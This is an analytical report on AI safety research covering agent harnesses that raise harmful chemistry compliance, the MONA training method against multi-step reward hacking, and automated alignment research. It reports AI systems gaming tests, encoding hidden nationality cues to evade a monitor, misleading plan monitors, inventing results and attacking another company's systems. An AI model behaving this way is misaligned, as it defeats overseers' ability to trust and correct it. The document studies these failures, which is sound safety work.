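Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formally proves that combining two safe systems can produce an unsafe one. Each rule in the framework names a set of capabilities that together produce another. To find everything a system can do, one starts with the capabilities it has, adds any whose requirements are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. A system with only one of them cannot reach f, but a system with both can. Spera says the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied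 similar failures for decades.

The theorem shows that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't show that any particular combination is unsafe. Spera also examined 900 records, from public benchmarks, of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier capability at once. Most such steps are ordinary, such as creating an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel booking, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous. The same procedure can identify forbidden combinations efficiently if someone has listed all the rules, but nobody could write a complete list for a general AI that finds new ways to combine its tools.

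Unlike a check of isolated components, LawZero's guardrail can take earlier outputs into account when it assesses the next one. Bengio and colleagues suggest controlling accumulated risk by dividing a total risk budget among the releases, if someone can establish how the small risks add up. If the designers allowed the odds of harm to double over 1,000 actions, and the effects compounded, each action could raise the odds by about 0.07%. A Predictor whose estimates were off by 1% could not enforce such a limit.

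*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on composition. Its experiments compared ordinary language models with and without a harness, the paper's term for the prompts and software that turn a model into an agent. The researchers gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. The models' weights did not change, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers were harmful.

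When Lee and colleagues made the requests directly, with three attempts at each, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of them by itself. The figure was 20% inside a harness called ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. In a fourth harness, STELLA, none of the four models did worse than it did alone. That 70-point rise for GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent was the largest in the study. For the other three models, most of the differences were larger in a test where an automated attacker kept adapting its requests:

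| Model | Harmful compliance alone | Range across the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, and Lee and colleagues ran the attacker test only once. No chemists checked whether the harmful answers would work. The largest differences are still too big for a few requests to explain. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of a harness cause them. They recommend repeating safety tests on the complete agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or control code changes.

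The models in this study had learned to refuse harmful requests, and refusals can depend on how a request looks. An honest Predictor should be less sensitive to this, because the probability that a compound is toxic doesn't depend on which program sends the question. LawZero could test this by putting the same questions to the Predictor directly and through the agent's code, with no relevant facts added. If the probabilities differed, tests of the Predictor alone would be weak evidence of how the guardrail performs inside an agent.

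### What the agent inherits from the Predictor

Code that only queries the Predictor doesn't change its weights, so a Predictor that had no goals before still has none inside an agent. If developers dislike the agent's goal, they can rewrite it, and the Predictor has no reason to resist. They can also ask the Predictor what the agent's plan would do, and it has no goal that would lead it to hide the plan's effects. These benefits depend on every other learned part of the system also having no goals. If a model trained on outcomes proposes the plans, its goals can influence which plans the Predictor evaluates.

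Other protections depend on how people use the Predictor, and building it into an agent can remove them. The Predictor has no memory between questions, which makes long schemes difficult, but a program that records each result can pursue one plan for months. The Predictor may also be well calibrated across all 100,000 plans and still be wrong about the one the program selects.

The number of plans considered therefore matters as much as the quality of the Predictor. At the rates in the table, a laboratory that used the Predictor to rank 20 proposed experiments would have about a 0.02% chance of a harmful one getting past the check, and its scientists could still reject it. An autonomous program that searched a million plans would almost certainly let a harmful one through.

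## Does rewarding only the next step prevent long-range planning?

Myopic training limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan, whereas another safety strategy limits how many plans it considers. The agent can take as many steps as a task needs, but training never rewards a step for its later results.

The idea has several sources. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a boxed agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator and earns reward only until the operator opens the door, so nothing it causes outside can affect its reward. Evan Hubinger and others studied myopia as a defence against deception, since a model that optimizes only for its current step has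 no incentive to behave well now in order to pursue other goals later. Process-based supervision scores the steps of a piece of work, with or without scoring its result. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI tested forms of it on mathematics problems in 2022 and 2023.

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through two or more steps that would not be enough separately. It does not address cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user.

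### Two ways to score a step

Suppose a task ends at step T, and let r_t be the reward for step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step t with the highest expected value of

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, so an action that earns nothing now can pay off by setting up a large reward later. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

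r_t + A_t,

where A_t is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, and can put a great deal of research into the estimate, but must not wait to see what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only those whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that when a MONA agent chooses a step, it has an incentive to control the state that step produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. It can therefore gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by arranging to mislead the overseer later.

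### First the tests, then the code

In one of their experiments, a language model receives a programming problem in plain English. It first writes ten tests, and a second model scores whether each test is valid and correct. It then writes code and earns a score for the share of its own tests that the code passes. The tests can all be correct and still be far too easy. The table gives invented scores for two ways of writing them, with γ set to 1:

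| Tests | Score for tests | Score for code | Ordinary objective in step one | MONA objective in step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One easy test, written ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training makes the easy tests more likely because they lead to a better score for the code. Under MONA, that score doesn't count towards the step that wrote the tests, so the varied tests become more likely. In step two, both methods reward code that passes the tests, but the varied tests describe the actual problem much better. The score for the tests serves as the approval here, since good tests are useful only for the code that follows.

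The trained models behaved much like this. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

This result depends on the scoring model preferring varied tests. Its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, so ten copies of a correct test could also score well. The podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner thought the scoring model probably had some bias towards thorough tests, as a human reviewer would, but the team had not tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. If both sets of tests scored the same, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage writing the easy ones.

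### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback in their main experiments, so the differences came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Process-based supervision scores each step, but it often credits a step with the scores of later steps too, so it can still reward a step for making a later cheat possible.

For the test-writing task, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 problems and ran each method ten times. They plotted the scores but gave no final figures. The ordinary version scored higher than the MONA version on the tests it wrote itself but lower on hidden, good-quality tests, and it was cheating heavily after about 500 training steps. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Some models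 also cheated in a single step, by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this.

In a second task, the same Gemini model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with spending gave the correct answer only 70% of the time.

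Both methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA model made about 70% of decisions correctly, the most anyone could expect without using nationality. The ordinarily trained model was nearly perfect because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, when a teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, it described her finances more favourably if her application said she was Welsh rather than English. Changing only the nationality made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much worse but did not affect the MONA model's.

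In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Ordinary training can therefore produce hidden messages even when there is no penalty to evade.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A game lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in a second box always raises the score. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates, taken from data that the DeepMind team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%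 of the time. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

The researchers obtained those figures with an ideal overseer, computing the approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly. When they added random errors to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead failed more often. Optimising over more steps helped the agents complete the task, but eventually they began cheating again. Even with large errors, agents performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer would not usually know how many steps an undiscovered cheat takes.

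A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, for example by hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing.

Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. The best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each set-up only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so this pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

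The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes a particular incentive that ordinary training creates. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. A research agent might take thousands of steps, and its overseer would rarely know the right answer in advance.

### Can the agent outdo its overseer?

A MONA agent learns only long-range strategies whose value the overseer can recognize, which might keep it close to the overseer's level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can do better. Suppose the approval for a step measures how well the overseer would do by taking over afterwards. The overseer's choice is among the agent's options, so the step with the highest total of immediate reward and approval is at least as good as that choice. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring step therefore does at least as well as the overseer would alone.

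An agent rewarded only for its next step can do considerably better than the person giving the feedback if recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. Lindner told Filan that he often reads research proposals he considers excellent but would never have come up with himself. He expects his feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does.

The method sacrifices more performance when only the agent could make use of a step. Suppose one research direction has a 40% chance of success if the overseer continues the work and a 45% chance if the agent does. Another has a 10% chance with the overseer and a 90% chance with the agent. An overseer who approves steps based on what they could do themselves would choose the first direction, which cuts the agent's chance of success from 90% to 45%. The overseer could instead judge each step on the assumption that the agent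 will continue, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right approach, but they would then have to predict what a more capable agent could achieve.

Wrong approvals do less harm when the agent can recover from them. A reader of *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, asked whether an agent using a computer would learn to impress its judges instead of doing its task. The reply was that an overseer might carelessly approve clicking "Menu" on a restaurant's website when the agent should be booking a table. The overseer would then approve going back, leaving the agent somewhat inefficient but not useless. That reply is reassuring for web pages, but an overseer who wrongly rejects an unusual research idea may never see what it would have led to.

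### A short-sighted objective and a far-sighted mind

MONA controls what training rewards, but the trained network may still plan far ahead. Richard Ngo made this criticism of myopic training in 2020. Models trained only to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs, and some networks learn to plan without a built-in planner. A language model also starts MONA training with whatever it has learned from human writing and any earlier training on outcomes. If it already had a long-term goal, it could take steps that both please the overseer and serve that goal, and MONA would keep rewarding it.

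Lindner agreed with Filan that a far-sighted schemer could score perfectly under MONA. But he thinks training is unlikely to produce one, because it changes the model gradually and a small move towards scheming should not earn any extra reward. MONA can also correct an agent that already cheats. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that always cheated at the start of MONA training stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent that started from scratch.

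That experiment is weaker evidence about hidden goals. Blocking the camera immediately lowered the approval the agent received, so training could correct the behavior. Training would have no such signal for a goal that never led to a disapproved step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA offers no guarantee. A step that looks best to the overseer may happen to set up a later cheat, or an agent may reason about its own situation and choose a step that commits its later selves to its goal.

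An agent with a shorter horizon can even do better at long-range aims. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. The short-sighted agent is lucky that the best first step leads to the best result. Farquhar and colleagues consider finding a cheat by such luck much less dangerous than searching for one.

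### How results get back into approval

An overseer has to think about the future to judge a step, and can be fooled by an imagined result as well as a real one. Filan retells an example of Ngo's in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves without realising that the book will be propaganda in favour of AI. Training rewards one paragraph at a time, but it still favours paragraphs that lead to the propaganda.

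Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar failure in the loan task. They had a model with frozen weights make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries because the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

The safety of MONA therefore depends on how closely approval tracks actual results. It is safest when overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve steps that would help. At the other extreme, an overseer could let the agent finish the real task and calculate approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval based on prediction markets falls in between. Traders might notice that a loan summary contains a hidden clue to the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast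 a high score. An overseer who saw only the forecast would unknowingly approve the cheat.

Filan pointed out that an overseer will reward a cheat only if they can foresee the high score but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thinks this is rare when people think a step through themselves, though he accepts that it could happen with prediction markets. Filan's other example is more worrying. If an AI sets up a company or a program to pursue some target, a person may see that the company or program will reach the target without knowing how. Managers often approve projects on this basis when they trust a team to deliver.

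Developers will also be tempted to base approval on results, because careful human judgement of every step is expensive, while a model trained on the outcomes of past tasks can score millions of steps cheaply. Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores derived from results, because these would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

### How laboratories train agents now

Some current training is already close to myopic. When people rate a single chatbot reply, or a program checks a single solution to a mathematics problem, the model gets its whole reward within what MONA would count as one step. MONA differs most from ordinary reinforcement learning when the model being trained is an agent. An agent may run a command, read the output and act again hundreds of times, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses the final result to reinforce all those actions.

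Developers publish few details about how they train their newest models, but they have reasons to do more of this kind of training. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that they may overcome a shortage of good data by training on interactions that AI systems generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. It is also hard to persuade developers to use MONA, because its agents will almost always score worse on the measured reward than agents from ordinary training, which optimises that reward directly. A laboratory would see the benefit only if it had a better measure that it did not use in training.

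Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to watch for cheating and correct it in the systems of 2025, and to consider MONA only once systems could cheat without anyone noticing. In the discussion of their blog post, a team member said there was not much serious reward hacking at the time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that advice look dated. An overseer who judged each step would probably not have approved of breaking into another company's systems. But the attack happened during an evaluation, so MONA could have helped only by changing what the models had learned beforehand.

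### Measuring the cost

Anyone relying on MONA for safety needs to know how much ability an agent loses on tasks where the overseer can't foresee the good moves. The best-known example of such a move is AlphaGo's 37th in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Many experts thought the move by DeepMind's system was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move.

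Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Lee and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously. People understood some of the new openings that programs discovered only after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. An overseer who looked a little way ahead, or a panel of experts who debated each move, might therefore have approved many of them.

Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and said that such programs are no longer very hard to train. Go suits this test because the program's real strength is easy to measure. Suppose the amateur won 10% of games against some reference program, an ordinarily trained program won 90%, and the MONA program won 70%. MONA would have kept three-quarters of the improvement. Researchers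 could repeat the test with weaker and stronger overseers, and separately check the positions where the overseer ranked the best move near the bottom. If MONA lost most of its advantage in those positions, a good average would be weak evidence that it works for tasks that depend on such moves.

Go has short games and rules that define success completely, so we can't use it to estimate how often good research steps look bad. Researchers could study this by asking reviewers to score old research proposals as a MONA overseer would, without knowing the results, and then counting how many of the successful proposals scored below those that led nowhere. If reviewers undervalued one success in ten, MONA might do little more than slow a laboratory down, but if they undervalued nine in ten, it would train the agent to avoid most of the steps that a hard critical task might need.

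## Can AI do alignment research before it becomes dangerous?

A more ambitious plan is to have AI do much of the research on AI safety, and reviewers who misjudge research steps would also be a problem here. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If AI could do it well enough, people could use each generation of systems to make the next one safe. This requires systems to become good enough at the research before they become too dangerous to trust with it.

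### From a minimal product to a research intern

In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, thought a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human researchers. He suggested they aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned just enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. In July 2023 OpenAI turned this into a programme called Superalignment. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team wanted to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because he thought alignment research, like much other work, is often easier to judge than to produce. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but laboratories kept the idea.

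*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how the plan would proceed over several generations. People first establish that one generation of research agents isn't scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents then help produce the evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation is safe, and the process repeats. Mistakes can build up. If each of ten generations had an independent 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, the chance that all ten judgements were correct would be about 60%.

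OpenAI's current goal, stated in *Research acceleration* (2026), is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says such a system could also work on safety and alignment. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

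In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's figures also don't separate alignment research from capabilities research, so they can't show which is speeding up more.

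### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most detailed case for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wants to build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could build a safe superintelligence alone could also build this AI and then have much faster help. Building it would not mean handing over control, because people could keep checking its work.

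Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research at the level of the best experts. Such an AI would probably need to solve alignment for its own purposes eventually. If he is right, someone will have an AI that can do this research before anyone loses control of one. But we can't infer from this how long before.

A capable system might still not produce good research. It could scheme, sabotaging its work or holding back its best ideas. Even without scheming, it might learn to produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, or the evaluators might be unable to tell whether the work is good. Carlsmith takes more mundane failures just as seriously. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to learn from, and a laboratory might not give the research enough time, staff or computing power.

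How much these problems matter depends on the work. Four kinds of alignment research differ in how far they seem to require pursuing outcomes and in how well people can check them:

| Work | Pursuit of outcomes | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Short-range, such as fixing code until it runs | Fairly easy, by reading the code and repeating the experiment |
| Proposing methods | Little for one proposal, more for a search through many | Easy if there is a test that people trust |
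| Judging evidence | None in principle, because the task is to estimate what is true | Hard when the evidence is indirect |
| Finding new concepts | Disputed | Hard until the concept leads to an experiment or a proof |

A system like LawZero's Predictor is well suited to judging evidence. Agents have the clearest advantage in running experiments, but their goals can be limited to the experiment, much as a theorem prover's goals are limited to a formal system.

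Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, success means a better score on a fixed measure. In the second, ordinary science, people judge experiments, predictions and mathematics, and have a good record of doing so. In the third, which he calls conceptual research and which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often still disagree. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it belongs with ordinary science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

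Much alignment research is ordinary science, and in some ways easier than biology, since researchers can look inside a network, change it and rerun an experiment at computer speed. Carlsmith would automate this research first and use it to find better ways to check conceptual alignment research. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI that hadn't been exposed to those results. If some way of questioning the AI reliably led them to the right results, it might also help people evaluate alignment research they can't judge directly.

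### Research that a benchmark can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the part of the plan that is easiest to check. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 train ten faults out of small open-weight models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, flattery, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

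For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, posted the score to a shared leaderboard and tried again. The agents could not see the benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

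The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A method that raised a benchmark score from 40% to 70% therefore scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

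For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on an extra benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

The researchers compared the agents with people on seven of the faults. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could each spend up to eight hours developing an idea. For each fault, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. In separate runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

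The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. But luck can't explain the improvement on all ten hidden benchmarks, because nobody had selected the methods for their scores on those benchmarks.

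The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the count could leave out kinds of cheating that this model tends to miss.

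A smaller experiment came closer to the full plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because outcome-based training can itself teach bad behaviour.

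### Research that only experts can judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that had no automatic score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

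Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, graphics processors for experiments, and web access. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the project members surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled those the original authors had started with.

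The agents were much worse at deciding what their results meant and what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

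The agents reported their failures honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught the error each time.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers acknowledge that some of their leads were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems on the second task, which makes them less likely to be peculiar to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and their result could soon be out of date. They couldn't properly test Anthropic's more capable Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

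Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents behind OpenAI's intern claim were all trained on outcomes. Their results are evidence about whether such systems can do alignment research before they become dangerous, but leave open whether a non-agentic system could do it at all. By the summer of 2026, agents trained on outcomes could reduce faults that had a score, but the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested could not answer an open research question. Other agents trained this way had already attacked Hugging Face. People could still stop them, so they were not yet dangerous enough to defeat the plan, but they had begun pursuing outcomes nobody asked for before anyone had shown that agents could do the harder research.

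### Errors that nobody intended

Even honest agents could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that someone has to combine all the research into one judgement about how likely the next system is to be scheming. People can't measure this directly by giving the system a chance to do serious harm and seeing what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much they can infer from it about the real danger.

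Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its new system is scheming, and then receives ten reassuring studies. If the studies were independent and each halved the odds of scheming, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. But the studies might all depend on the same theory of how AI systems form goals. If there were a 20% chance that the theory was wrong and the studies therefore provided no evidence, the probability of scheming would be about 10%. A laboratory that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk a hundredfold, although each study might be sound if the theory were right.

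Human researchers make this mistake too, but AI could make it more common. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. They can also produce far more studies than people have time to compare. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may be ones people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.

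Other sciences usually recover from such errors. Physicists once believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but experiments and a better theory eventually changed their minds. But a laboratory that wrongly declares a powerful system safe might not be able to correct its mistake.

An AI without goals, such as LawZero's Predictor, would have no reason to please the reviewers of its research, but it too could become overconfident if its evidence rested on a shared mistake.

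### Does the hard part need an agent?

Yudkowsky's 2021 argument is strongest for the parts of alignment research that people find hardest to check. Finding a new way to align powerful AI requires a researcher to pursue a distant goal through months of dead ends, decide where further effort is worthwhile, and imagine how a clever system might get round each safeguard. A system that could do all this would have much of what it needed to pursue other difficult outcomes, including escape. Unlike a theorem prover, which can be ignorant of people and computers, an alignment researcher has to study deception, monitoring and training, which a hostile system would also want to understand.

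The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed fit this argument well. Their agents could carry out the steps but lacked the judgement to abandon a failing approach, the persistence to start again and a sense of how to use their time. Developers might try to teach these abilities by rewarding agents for the success of whole projects, but training on such distant results is more likely to produce a dangerous agent.

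Ngo thought alignment research needed less agency than other decisive tasks, and he expected AI to far surpass people at it before far surpassing them at seeking power. Alignment research doesn't require running an organisation or winning over the public, and much of its output is text and code, which people can examine before they act on it.

People can also supply some of the direction that agents lack. A supervisor who looked at the failing NeurIPS projects on the first evening could have told the agents to start again. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which people choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This slows the work, as it does with any AI that has to wait for people. Human direction also works only while people can recognise a promising direction, and they find this hardest with new concepts.

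In a later essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that AIs can be useful researchers without long-term goals of their own. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, because of what those actions are rather than their consequences. He thinks such motivations can tolerate more error. A slightly wrong idea of the best possible future could be disastrous if a powerful system pursued it to the limit, whereas an imperfect aversion to sabotage might still prevent sabotage at every opportunity.

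If Carlsmith is right, the plan could work even if good research requires consequentialist thinking. A system could search hard for an informative experiment while refusing to consider tampering with its supervisors' computers. He concedes that a system with some long-term goal might find the nearest harmful strategy that its aversions don't rule out, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such aversions in systems smarter than people. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that current training doesn't instil them reliably.

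### Letting an untrusted system design its successor

In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked AI companies not to use untrusted systems to design the next generation, which he called the "most crazy, dangerous bet". He argued that current models can often tell when people are testing them, so a system that appears honest may only be pretending. A deceptive system could pass its aims on to its successor or leave weaknesses in the successor's safeguards. He wants a very high standard of evidence before any AI takes on this work. Wiblin expected companies to fall well short of that and reassure themselves that an AI asked to monitor itself had reported no problems.

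The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early Claude Opus 4.8 is a small version of what Bengio opposes. Its safeguards were sensible for a test, since Sonnet could supply only training data and the researchers rejected any result that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. But the experiment measured only ten faults, so others could have gone unnoticed.

Bengio instead proposes developing Scientist AI and establishing its honesty before building agents from it. Such a system could help design its successors with less risk of steering them towards its own aims. The main objection is that there may not be enough time. LawZero would need billions of dollars to train a Scientist AI as large as the leading models, and AI companies are moving quickly with their current methods. Bengio told Wiblin that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to those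 methods, and that it would be irrational not to try a different one, even without a guarantee of success.

OpenAI answers this kind of objection in its September post, though it doesn't mention Bengio. It argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. It says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it promises to slow down or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough.

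OpenAI also admits that it doesn't know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve their successors largely by themselves. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

This reply accepts much of Bengio's concern and disagrees mainly about what to do while it remains unresolved. Its weakest part is the promise to stop, on which the plan depends. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those models may have been safer to work on, but the episode suggests a pause on one system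 can redirect research without slowing it much.

### Research without an answer key

The strongest evidence for the plan would be success on alignment problems that have no automatic score. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with, say, 50 unpublished alignment projects. They could mix the agents' papers with papers by people who had worked on the same questions, without telling graders who wrote each one. If the agents did as well as good human researchers, that would show they can do more than improve a score. Because false reassurance would do more harm than a dull paper, the original authors could also look for results that seemed convincing but were wrong.

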